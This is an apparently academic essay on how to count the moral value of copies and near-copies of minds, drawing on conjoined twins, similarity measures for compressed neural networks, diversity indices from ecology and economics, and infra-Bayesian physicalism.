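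Tatiana and Krista Hogan may be a real case of shared mental states. They are conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a band of tissue between their thalami, which relay signals from the senses. Cochrane (2020), in *A case of shared consciousness*, reports that Tatiana can describe what Krista's eyes see while her own are covered. When Tatiana fell while sledging, Krista said she felt it but it didn't hurt her, though both cried. Most of this evidence comes from documentaries and newspapers, and Cochrane accepts that nearly any behaviour would also fit two separate but similar sets of experiences. He still concludes that the twins probably share some experiences, because he thinks the brain produces each piece of conscious content in a particular place.

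Cochrane's account allows a shared experience to play different roles in two minds. Two people could share the sound of the note D while one hears it with an F sharp, as part of a major chord, and the other with an F natural, as part of a minor one. They could also share a taste that one enjoys and the other dislikes. For example, Tatiana likes ketchup, and Krista tries to stop her eating it.

If a shared taste pleases one twin and disgusts the other, no single score for the taste can be right, because its value comes from two different reactions, and each should be counted. If the twins share the reaction itself, as they might with a pain, counting it once fits Bostrom's treatment of his partly doubled circuit. Someone who thinks the number of suffering subjects is what matters will count it twice, and nothing known about the twins refutes that view.

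However, counting shared states once for every subject can greatly inflate totals. *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* describes a case in which the whole population of China forms one mind, and raises the question of whether everyone except one inessential person forms another mind with its own moral weight. Suppose a mind has 100 parts, each worth 1, and would still be a mind without any one of them. It then contains 100 smaller minds of 99 parts each. Counting all 101 minds in full gives a total of 10,000, but counting each part once gives 100. Anyone who counts shared suffering once per subject therefore needs a reason not to count the smaller minds. Bostrom's requirement of independence could provide one, as it might against Pruss's extra mind, but it might also imply that two variants sharing 90 components count as less than two minds.

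## Measurements on perturbed and compressed neural networks

Engineers regularly compress trained neural networks and run them next to the originals, which nobody can do with a mind. Researchers have compared many of these altered networks with their originals, so we can check whether different measures of similarity agree on large, real programs. None of these measurements is evidence that any network has experiences or value.

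A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer contains units called neurons, and each neuron calculates a number, called its *activation*, from a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers. Training sets the *weights* in these sums. The weights then stay the same for every input, like the text of a program, while the activations change with the input, like the states of a run. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word.

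*Quantisation* stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, and *pruning* removes some weights or whole layers. Unlike merging bisimilar states, both methods usually change what the program does, so they produce near-variants.

### Measuring behaviour and internal states

The simplest behavioural measure is the *disagreement rate*, the share of inputs for which two networks give different top answers. Other measures compare probabilities. If one network gives output v the probability p(v) and the other gives it q(v), then

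total variation = ½ × the sum over all v of |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = the sum over all v of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v))

For example, after showing "content", M shows it again with probability 0.9, and NUDGED does so with probability 0.89. The total variation distance between their next-word distributions is 0.01, which is also the lowest chance of a mismatch under any coupling. The KL divergence is about 0.0005. The disagreement rate is zero because "content" is the more likely next word for both.

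*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a popular measure of internal similarity, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks and record one layer's activations from each in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They subtract each column's average and calculate

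CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. The score is high if inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

Renumbering the neurons doesn't affect CKA, so it avoids the problem information distance has with shuffled tables. But reversing the sign of every activation doesn't affect it either. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, which outputs +1 when M shows "content" and −1 when M shows "distress". The corresponding neuron in FLIPPED has the opposite sign at every step, yet the CKA between the two layers is exactly 1.

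*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 measures of internal similarity, which differ in which changes to the internal states leave the score unaffected. It concludes that we can't generally expect internal and behavioural measures to correlate. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal states, although if two networks' outputs differ greatly, their internal states must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference.

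### Similar averages, different answers

Engineers have usually judged compressed language models by their average accuracy on standard tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantised by six methods with the 16-bit originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but five of the six methods *flipped* many results, up to 13.6%, from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

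Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, which is surprising because a wrong answer that changes on a four-choice question has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by noting that the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two answers tends to be smaller when the top answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. On one multiple-choice test, a 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Models with many flips also did significantly worse than the originals in open-ended conversation.

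*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) analysed 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models, which score other models' replies. In one case, compression made 60 of 2,985 decisions worse and 59 better.

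| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Results that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Singh: median for compressed models from around 2023 | 2.6 | 13.7% |
| Singh: median for newer compressed models | 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Singh: two 4-bit versions of one model, on maths problems | 0.6 | 17.7% |
| Singh: one compressed model, on 198 questions | 0 | 34.3% |
| *The Vulnerability Window*: one 4-bit reward model | 0.03 | 4.0% |

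The third and fourth rows are extreme cases Singh chose as illustrations, and the medians cover only results that people decided to publish. Newer methods cause about a third as many flips, but the change in accuracy has shrunk by almost the same factor, so it still understates the number of flips about fivefold.

Accuracy can't change by more than the share of results that flip. But *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) also proves that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that individual answers stay the same. If the firm storing Shriya's backup checked only her average mood after compression, it could miss that a third of her days had changed from good to bad or from bad to good.

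Measured similarity also depends on the test questions. In *The Vulnerability Window*, compression changed 12–13% of decisions on one deliberately difficult set of comparisons, but only a few percent on easy ones. Two networks can therefore look nearly identical because nobody has tested them on hard cases.

### How much disagreement is just chance

Chat models often pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same weights can produce different replies, just as two runs of M can show different words. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares labels for two models' replies to 562 prompts. The labels differed between two runs of the same original weights on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for the other. They differed between the original and its 4-bit version on 18.1% and 19.4% of prompts, respectively. These increases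 could be due to chance, but compression made one model's labels for individual prompts less consistent from run to run.

Comparisons are clearer if the models always pick the most probable token, because running the original again then changes nothing. An 8-bit version changes the wording of most replies but only 3–10% of the labels, and the overall rate of each kind of label stays about the same. The 8-bit version is therefore much closer to the original when we compare averages than when we compare words. Similarly, the overlap between two sorting methods depended on what counted as a state.

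Even rare differences in token choice can change most replies. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), a compressed model picked the same token as the original more than 96% of the time when both had the same preceding text. If each choice independently had a 4% chance of differing, fewer than 2% of 100-token replies would be identical. After the first difference, the models no longer have the same preceding text.

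Behavioural measures can also disagree with one another. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 language models with their originals, given the same preceding text. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret, partly because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. If NUDGED's probability of leaving content were 0.12 instead of 0.11, its total variation from M would double, but its KL divergence would nearly quadruple.

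Almeida Felicio also considered pairs of compression methods that researchers had tested on different models and texts, and whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. In 11% of these pairs, KL divergence was lower for the method that changed more tokens. The same was true of total variation in only 1% of pairs.

### Internal scores that don't track behaviour

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, started with a network that sorted small photos into ten categories with 85.9% accuracy. They trained it further to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. They raised or lowered the scores for all pairs of layers, and accuracy never fell below 85.4%. They also arranged the grid of scores into pictures of a goblin and a carrot, with little effect on accuracy.

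Networks with similar accuracy could give different answers here too, but CKA can also fall when no answer changes. Davari and colleagues prove that moving the activations for a single input far from the rest can greatly reduce CKA. Suppose a neuron outputs −1 for half of 10,000 photos and +1 for the other half, and the next layer uses only the number's sign. If the output for one photo rises from 1 to a billion, every answer stays the same, but the CKA between the old and new activations falls from 1 to about 0.0001.

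A model can also keep a high similarity score after losing all of the tested ability. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), language models with half their layers removed answered test questions no better than chance, but their remaining layers still had high CKA with the originals' deep layers. In *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), image classifiers often kept similarity scores above 0.8 after pruning removed 40% of their weights, while their accuracy often fell much more steeply.

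Some high similarity scores are statistical errors. When a layer has far more neurons than there are test inputs, random activations put all the inputs about equally far apart, so unrelated networks seem to arrange them similarly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that CKA between unrelated random activations can approach 1, and that a corrected formula fixes this. The corrected score would still be high for a network that has kept similar activations but can no longer answer questions.

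Internal and behavioural measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to resist tiny changes to photos that would otherwise cause mistakes. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, more resistant classifiers had more similar internal states but agreed less often about what ordinary photos showed. Among the most resistant classifiers, three of the four internal measures gave higher similarity for photos the classifiers disagreed about than for photos they agreed about.

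Much of the disagreement came from the final layer. Replacing that layer with a newly trained one made the classifiers agree more often. The link between resistance and internal similarity was much less consistent on two other photo collections, so the reversal isn't a general rule.

### Training again from a different random start

Training usually begins with random weights, so repeating it with different random numbers produces another network for the same task. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports that such networks become more alike as their layers get wider, with CKA approaching 1.

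*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares attention, or how strongly a model draws on each part of a text, across 50 training runs of the Pythia language models, ten at each of five sizes. Each run's agreement with the average of the other nine of that size was 0.78 for models with 14 million weights, 0.95 for 160 million and 0.94 for 410 million. In a broader comparison of Pythia models, agreement was 0.83 on real text and 0.60 on random tokens, though the texts also differed in length.

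*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between language models trained with different random seeds, throughout training. After an initial phase of nearly uniform predictions, the models quickly became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smaller ones.

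Two networks can also perform about equally well with different internal arrangements. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, trained the same kind of image classifier more than once. In one network, the activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, but in another they lay between those for cars and horses. The two networks had almost equal average prediction errors, 1.19 and 1.18, but their internal similarity was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the activations match after the best linear adjustment.

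Nielsen and colleagues also prove a result that resembles the jump in bisimilarity distance. For a broad class of networks, and under a mild condition, exactly equal output probabilities guarantee that one network's final internal states are a linear transformation of the other's. The guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly equal. In one series of constructed pairs, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while internal similarity stayed at about 0.001. This can happen because when a network gives one answer almost all the probability, large differences in how it arranges the other answers internally barely affect its output.

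They define another distance between outputs that does limit the internal difference, much as a Lipschitz bound limits differences in value. But their photo classifiers were too far apart by this distance for the limit to rule out any internal difference.

When internal measures disagree, it is hard to tell which is right. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that there is no external standard for a good similarity score, so researchers can test a measure only against controls within the comparison itself. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by deciding which outputs a copy has to preserve and measuring those, but they still have to choose how to read them. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting final answers from a model's text raised its measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the text was identical.

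## Proposed rules for counting near-copies

To value several similar minds together, we need a rule for adding them up, as well as a measure of how much they differ. Wei Dai posed the case of the 100 identical simulations in 2009 in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, and linked to it again in November 2025 in a list called *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. In the meantime, several people have suggested rules, mostly in blog posts and comments. Economists and ecologists have exact formulas for a related problem, measuring how varied a group of species is.

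### Armstrong's three options

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Dai in 2009, argued that the 100 simulations have a clear answer only because they never diverge. If they differ at all, there are a hundred versions of each person, with slightly different thoughts and goals, and the differences will grow. He described three ways to count them:

- *Full count:* a copy that diverges at all is a different person and counts as one.
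- *Information count:* a copy counts for as much new information as it takes to describe it, given the original.
- *Capped count:* a copy counts by information up to a cutoff, and beyond that it is simply a separate person.

If D(a, b) is the distance between two minds, in units that put the cutoff at 1, the capped count is

M(a, b) = min(D(a, b), 1)

The table shows what a new mind would add if the cutoff were a million bits. The distances are invented.

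| New mind | Bits from the nearest existing mind | Full count | Information count | Capped count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly edited copy | 20 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Copy that diverged some time ago | 250,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ordinary stranger | 50 million | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Eccentric | 200 million | 1 | 200 | 1 |

Armstrong thinks the full count gives too much weight to tiny changes. The information count has the opposite fault, because it makes the eccentric worth four ordinary strangers. One commenter was willing to accept this and thought it explained why human suffering matters more than ant suffering. After reading Bostrom's paper on duplicated brains, the commenter decided that a replica elsewhere doesn't reduce a person's value at all.

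Armstrong's reason for the cap is largely practical. Human minds are very similar, so he sees little to gain in theory from ranking people by how unusual they are, and much danger in practice. He also thinks the cap matches how we already treat people, since we can say that A is very like B without doubting that they are separate individuals with separate rights. He would still give special status to extremely unusual minds and to the last few members of a species, which the formula doesn't do.

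Other commenters objected that the cutoff is arbitrary, since a mind just below it hardly differs from one just above. Armstrong replied that the rule treats such minds almost the same. Minds at distances 0.999 and 1.001 count as 0.999 and 1, so only the slope changes suddenly, from 1 to 0. His reply shows that there is no jump in value, but it doesn't settle where to put the cutoff. Moving it from one million bits to ten million would cut the value of the diverged copy from 0.25 to 0.025. Another comment on Dai's post suggests that the cutoff should presumably be smaller than the distance between identical twins, since nobody has ever proposed that twins should share a single person's moral weight.

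Capping the count can't correct for a bad distance measure. FLIPPED, which shows "distress" whenever M would show "content", is about 20 bits from M. If M is already running, the capped count gives FLIPPED 0.00002 of a mind's weight, so its misery hardly counts. Under the discounted distance that counts every mismatch, the two machines are 0.56 apart, so FLIPPED would count for more than half a mind. Armstrong suggested that the distance D would probably have something to do with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the kind of distance that gets this case wrong.

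### Thick wires and lost memories

*Unique Entity Ethics Solves the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021) holds that any number of identical minds matter exactly as much as one. Its main argument is close to Bostrom's divided computer but reaches the opposite conclusion, that sliding in the insulation creates no new person because it never changes the flow of electrons. The post adds that a person running on wires 100 times as thick surely doesn't matter 100 times as much. Bostrom can agree, because he thinks a thick wire supports only one experience until insulation divides it.

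The post describes a drug that erases the day's memories when you fall asleep. Most people would find this unpleasant, but few would think they were about to die. The post therefore argues that a version of you with one extra day of memories is less than a whole additional person. The pair might count as 1.001 people or 1.5, as long as the count rises continuously as they diverge.

Those two figures differ by a factor of 500 in what the copy adds, and continuity gives no reason to prefer either. The drug example is also a doubtful guide to the value of the copy's experiences, since forgetting a day of torture wouldn't make the torture a thousandth as bad. At most, the example shows how little is lost when a version of you disappears and a very similar one survives.

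The post describes a limit on the total value of a population as a welcome consequence of its rule. As a population grows, each new person more closely resembles someone already in it and so adds less value. This blocks some versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. A commenter named Donald replies that there may be enough distinct lives barely worth living for the conclusion to return on a large scale.

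Donald also describes a million people in a hellscape, each with a different small joy that makes life slightly more bearable. Suppose each life is worth −9 with its joy and −10 without. The joys make the lives distinct, so the total is −9 million. Without them, the lives are nearly identical, so the population counts as little more than one person and the total is close to −10. Under the rule, it is therefore better to take the joys away, although this makes everybody worse off.

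### The sliced water computer and the shrimp

One effective altruist has applied a similar rule to shrimp farming. The argument begins with another version of the divided computer, one that runs on water. If every running copy counts in full, slicing this computer lengthwise creates a second person, and pouring the water out of one half kills somebody. Yet pouring half the water out of the unsliced computer would have harmed nobody. Under the proposed rule, which avoids this result, killing a mind is wrong in proportion to how much it differs from the most similar mind running at the time.

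People kill about 500 billion farmed shrimp and 25 trillion wild ones each year. The argument rests on a guess that there are 10,000 meaningfully different shrimp minds at birth and a million different environments, which allows 10 billion distinct shrimp lives. On average, about 2,550 of the shrimp killed each year would share each life, and all but one of them would add nothing.

This would change which reforms are worthwhile. About 50 farmed shrimp share each life, so improving a tenth of farms would almost never reach all 50. If shrimp were spread among farms at random, the chance of reaching all 50 copies of any one life would be one in 10⁵⁰. On this argument, such a reform is worth almost nothing, and making farms more uniform could be an improvement even if the average shrimp suffered more. Here this kind of result is a recommendation, although Donald offered it as an objection.

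The author calls the numbers complete guesses and admits that torturing two identical human bodies seems worse than torturing one. The rule makes value proportional to difference, but the calculation sorts lives into types and gives no weight to differences within a type. One commenter points out that shrimp's eyes may update what they see 30 or more times a second, or about 2.6 million times a day, so two shrimp that have been conscious for a day are very unlikely to have had exactly the same experiences.

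Commenters also objected, much as Bostrom does, that the existence of a copy doesn't make torture harmless. Otherwise, your own torture wouldn't matter as long as a copy elsewhere was going through it too.

Another reply is that counting every copy in full produces no objectionable jump. Suppose each half of the sliced computer runs M, which scores 2/3 per tick on average. If somebody pours out one half after 100 ticks, slicing has added about 67 points. If they pour it out after one tick, slicing has added 2/3 of a point, and if they pour it out at once, it has added nothing. The extra value builds up gradually from zero, so only the slope of the total changes suddenly, as with Armstrong's cap. The commenter adds that slicing the computer one node at a time might smooth out the change in slope as well.

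### When the total depends on the order

Armstrong's formula compares only two minds. Suppose there are three, with A and C at distance 1 from each other and B halfway between them, at 0.5 from each. A natural extension counts the first mind as 1 and gives each later mind its distance from the nearest one already counted. The total then depends on where we start:

- A, then B, then C: 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2
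- A, then C, then B: 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5

The same three minds exist either way, so it is hard to see why their value should depend on the order in which someone lists them or switched them on.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem for species. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, built a measure of a collection's diversity out of the distances between pairs of its members. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied it to the world's 15 species of crane. The diversity V of a set S is

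V(S) = the largest value, over every member i, of V(S without i) + the distance from i to its nearest neighbour in S

Weitzman didn't write about minds, so applying the formula to them is only an illustration. A set with one member gets a fixed starting value. If that value is 1, leaving out B gives V(A, C) + 0.5 = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Leaving out A gives V(B, C) + 0.5 = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and leaving out C also gives 2. The diversity is in effect the largest total over every order of leaving members out, which here is 2.5.

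*Evaluation of Genotypic Diversity Measurements Exploited in Real-Coded Representation* (2015) lists the properties that Weitzman wanted from a diversity measure, including continuity and *twinning*, which means that a member at distance zero from an existing one adds no diversity. A theory of value with both properties would agree with Unification about exact copies but avoid its sudden jump.

Order matters here because B lies between A and C. Every order would give the same total if the distances were *ultrametric*, meaning that among any three minds the two largest distances are equal. Distances on a family tree are ultrametric if every branch changes at the same steady rate. Several Shriyas restored from successive backups would meet this condition if they all drifted apart at that rate. *Towards Tractability of the Diversity of Query Answers* (2024) proves that calculating Weitzman's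 diversity is efficient for ultrametric distances but NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set.

Weitzman's formula ignores some differences that seem relevant. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives an example with two items, A and B, that are 21 apart. We can add either of two further items, both at distance 9 from A but at different distances from B. Adding the one further from B seems to create slightly more variety, yet the score is 21 + 9 = 30 in both cases, because only the nearest neighbour counts. To find a better measure, Dowden wrote down properties that seem obviously desirable, and proved that one natural list of them is contradictory.

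### Effective numbers

Another approach, from ecology, compares each individual with the whole group instead of its nearest neighbour. Leinster (2011), in *Measuring Diversity*, explains a measure that he developed with Christina Cobbold. It scores the similarity of two individuals from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). An individual's *ordinariness* is its average similarity to all members of the group, including itself. In the simplest version, diversity is 1 divided by the average ordinariness. The result is an *effective number*, meaning that a group with diversity 10 is as varied as ten equally common species with nothing in common.

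Leinster stresses that the mathematics isn't specifically about biology, but applying it to minds is again an illustration. If N minds all have similarity z to one another, each has ordinariness (1 + (N − 1)z)/N, so

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)z)

Two minds with similarity 0.9 count as 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Adding more minds with the same pairwise similarity z raises the count towards a limit of 1/z, here about 1.11. The full measure has a setting that controls how much weight rare types get. Leinster and Meckes (2015) prove in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* that this setting makes no difference when every mind has the same average similarity to the group, as here.

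The next table compares the rules for minds that are all at distance 0.1 from one another, treating similarity as 1 minus distance.

| Number of minds | Full count | Weitzman's diversity | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 1.11 |

Weitzman's formula and the effective number give nearly the same count for two minds, but their counts for a thousand differ by a factor of about 90. We therefore can't choose between them using judgements about a single pair, such as the case of the person who takes the memory drug. The shrimp argument depends on which is right. If the 2,550 shrimp that supposedly share a life differed from one another by 0.02, they would count as about 52 lives by Weitzman's formula and as 1.02 by the effective number.

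Because of the 1/z ceiling, if any two humans had a similarity of only one in a million, eight billion of them would have an effective number of just under one million. Armstrong's cutoff prevents this by setting the similarity of sufficiently different minds to exactly zero. Leinster instead suggests converting a distance d into a similarity with the formula e^(−td), where t is a scale factor. This gives a smooth curve with no cutoff, but similarity never reaches zero, and someone still has to choose t.

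Effective numbers can also fall when a mind is added. A and C, at distance 1, have similarity 0 and count as 2. If B joins them, with similarity 0.5 to each, the average similarity of a random pair rises from 1/2 to 5/9 and the effective number drops to 1.8. Under Weitzman's formula, adding B raises the total from 2 to 2.5. Leinster and Meckes note that the most diverse mixture of a given list of species can leave some of them out, and for these three minds it leaves out B. This is reasonable for a measure of variety, which depends only on proportions. They point out that half of a well-mixed forest can burn down without changing its diversity. But if we valued minds this way, destroying half of them might not reduce their total value, and destroying B would increase it.

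### Adding up experiences

The Saturation View from Forethought applies a similarity discount to minds and avoids both problems. It takes welfare into account from the start and uses experiences as its basic units. It treats each good experience as a light that shines on its own type and on similar types. As more good experiences are added, each type's brightness rises more and more slowly towards a maximum. A world's value is its total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

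A simplified version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. An experience with a welfare of 6, of a type in the middle of one side, gives 1 unit of light to each of six squares. A square with x units of light has a brightness of x/(x + 1), so the first experience produces a total brightness of 6 × 1/2 = 3. A second identical experience raises the total to 4, and a third raises it to 4.5. No number of copies can bring it to 6, but a variety of experiences can bring it close to 9. The order of the experiences makes no difference, because brightness depends only on how much light each square receives. One more good experience always increases the total.

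In Forethought's preferred version, brightness rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are a great many similar experiences. A second Shriya would therefore add nearly as much as the first, and the discount would matter only for something like a universe full of copies. This is much closer to Duplication than Armstrong's rule is, although Forethought shares his worry about eccentrics. If the basic units were whole lives, the theory would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common ones, which is a major reason why it uses experiences instead.

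The two proposals also discount copies for different reasons. *Unique entity ethics* denies that a copy adds anything to count, whereas the Saturation View accepts that the extra experiences exist and holds that variety makes a world better. *Valuing Diversity* also argues that variety makes a world better, other things being equal. *Population ethics and the value of variety* tests this claim by comparing two groups of ten people, all equally happy, and finds the group whose members are all different more valuable than the group whose members are all alike. *The Reified Referent* objects that a change can't make the world better if no individual gains from it.

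Suffering is harder for the theory to handle. Forethought leans towards thinking that a hell with many forms of torture is worse than one in which everybody endures the same torture, even if that torture is the worst of them, but finds this less clear than the case for variety in good lives. If suffering saturates too, adding more of the same eventually makes the world almost no worse. In the nine-square example, suppose that experiences of one type on the side of the grid have a total welfare of −5,994. Each of six squares then has 999 units of darkness, and the world's value is −5.994. Doubling the suffering lowers the value only to −5.997. Adding one barely pleasant experience with a welfare of 0.005 raises it by about 0.005, so doing both counts as an improvement.

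Forethought calls this the problem of "cheap suffering", and considers its view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against that view. If the limit were extremely high, the problem would arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. Letting suffering add up without limit would remove the problem, but then a tiny chance of enough additional suffering could outweigh almost any good outcome.

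### Who bears the discount

If two near-copies count as 1.05 people, it isn't clear which of them counts as 0.05 of a person. One commenter on Dai's post suggested that the ten-billionth human might be worth less than the last spotted owl, because humans are so similar. Another asked whether somebody would choose the ten-billionth human by lottery and tell her she had lost.

The effective number doesn't assign the discount to either copy. Deleting either one alone lowers the total only from 1.05 to 1, so most of the pair's value is lost only if both are deleted. We could instead divide the total equally, which gives each copy about 0.53. But then anyone who copies Shriya without her consent cuts Shriya's weight almost in half.

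Another of Dai's commenters accepts this kind of division for exact copies. A person would receive one vote and one share of moral weight at birth, and any later copies would have to agree on how to split them or who should have them. Otherwise people could multiply their votes by copying themselves. The rule works better for votes than for pain. A commenter replying to the shrimp argument imagines a torturer who tells the victim not to worry, because ten billion copies will suffer the same torture. The argument's author answered that the copies together still count as one person, which is bad enough. The commenter replied that each copy's torture would then have one ten-billionth of its usual weight, so if only one copy received a pleasant back scratch afterwards, the back scratch could outweigh that copy's share of the torture.

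Weitzman's crane example shows the effect of considering only how much value each deletion would remove. The black crowned crane and the grey crowned crane are close relatives, 86 units apart on his genetic scale, and each is at least 336 units from every other crane. Losing one would reduce diversity by roughly 86 units, but losing the other as well would reduce it by at least another 336. Weitzman put the chance of extinction within 50 years at 19% for the black crane and 6% for the grey one. If conservationists could move one percentage point of risk from the grey crane to the black one, the chance of losing both would fall from 1.14% to 1%, and expected diversity would rise. The formula therefore favours protecting the safer species even when this puts the endangered one at greater risk. Applied to Shriya and a near-copy, it would favour protecting the safer of the two and treating the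 other as a spare, even if both wanted to live.

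## Formal theories that give value to computations

The rules for counting near-copies all start from a list of the minds that are running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, instead derives which computations are running from a description of the physical world. An agent's losses depend only on those computations and their results. Kosoy and Appel developed the theory for AI systems that have to reason about a world they are part of, but it also makes one version of computationalism about value precise enough to test on copies and near-variants.

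### Which answers the world settles

The theory describes computations by their answers. Γ (gamma) is the set of all possible combinations of answers to the computations under consideration. If the only computation is 7 × 9, one member of Γ has the answer 63 and another has 42, because somebody who hasn't worked it out can't rule out either. Marcus Ogren uses this example in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory. A second set, α (alpha), contains the members of Γ that are consistent with everything that happens in the physical world. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, only members with the answer 63 remain in α. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, α still includes members with the answer 42 as well. A computation is *instantiated* when every member of α gives it the same answer.

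An agent's loss is a function L(γ, α), where γ is the member of Γ with the correct answers, and lower losses are better. γ must belong to α, since nothing that happens can rule out the correct answers. Loss therefore depends on what the answers are and which of them are settled by what happens in the world, but not on what the machines are made of.

Unlike information distance, this approach deals correctly with STORED, the compressed file that nobody runs. The world would look the same whatever M's code would have displayed, so M isn't instantiated. However, α covers the whole history of the world, so one run of M settles whether it is instantiated, and a second run a century later doesn't change α.

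A program's steps matter only if Γ includes them as separate computations. If Γ includes only the final moment that Aguirre's djinn calculates, the shortcut formula instantiates that moment as fully as a long simulation would. Kosoy and Appel's loss function is stricter about simulated worlds. It counts a stretch of simulated history as real only if the physical world determines the steps that lead up to it, so a single moment that the djinn calculates with the formula would normally not count.

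### From physics to computations

Kosoy tells Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that we can tell whether a program is running by comparing how the world would look if the program's answer were 0 with how it would look if the answer were 1. The program is running if the two could never look alike, and there is no sign that it is if they would look exactly the same. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that it is running.

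The *bridge transform* makes this precise. It starts with a belief about which combinations of answers and physical states are possible, and finds the sets α that are compatible with it. A set is compatible if every member could replace the correct answer without creating a combination that the belief excludes. Suppose a screen always displays a program's answer, and now shows 0. The set {0, 1} is not compatible, because replacing 0 with 1 would make the answer 1 while the screen showed 0. Only {0} is compatible, so the program is running.

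For a program with two possible answers, Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest possible probability that it doesn't run is 1 minus the total variation between the distributions of physical states that result from the two answers. This gives a new way to look at Bostrom's unreliable gates. Suppose a program's one-bit answer passes along a chain of n gates, each of which copies it correctly with probability r. If a description of the world includes only the last gate's output, the total variation is (2r − 1)ⁿ. If it includes every gate's output, the total variation is 2r − 1, because the first gate's output contains all the evidence about the answer.

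These are the two formulas that fitted Bostrom's argument equally well. For a long chain of slightly unreliable gates, the detailed description makes it very likely that the program is running, but the less detailed one gives almost no guarantee that it is. The theory provides a number, but that number depends on how detailed the description of the machine is. The number is also a probability that the computation is running, whereas Bostrom wanted an amount of experience.

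Kosoy and Appel also prove that the result of the bridge transform changes continuously with the agent's beliefs, provided the sets of answers and physical states are finite. If physical quantities can vary continuously, the result can jump. Suppose a lamp has brightness 1 if the program's answer is 0, and brightness 1 + ε if the answer is 1. The program counts as running for any ε above zero, but not when ε is zero, because then nothing depends on its answer. The undiscounted bisimilarity distance between M and its near-variants jumps in much the same way.

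### Why running more was never worse

Now suppose the screen stays blank whatever the answer is. The set {0, 1} passes the test, as it should. But if the correct answer is 0, the set {0} passes too, because it has no other member to substitute for 0. The original bridge transform therefore limits how large α can be, but not how small, so an agent can never be certain that a program isn't running.

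Kosoy defends this on the grounds that any description of the world may leave something out. Kosoy tells Filan that, for all anybody knows, something smaller than quantum fields encodes many suffering humans. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has the same limit when it considers whether an agent with a particular history of observations exists. The highest probability that such an agent exists is always 1, so only the highest probability that it doesn't exist is informative.

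The way the theory handles uncertainty restricts what an agent can want. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. If it wanted a program not to run, the worst case would always be that the program was running, whatever the agent did, so the wish could never affect its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore adopted the *monotonicity principle*, under which loss never increases when more computations run.

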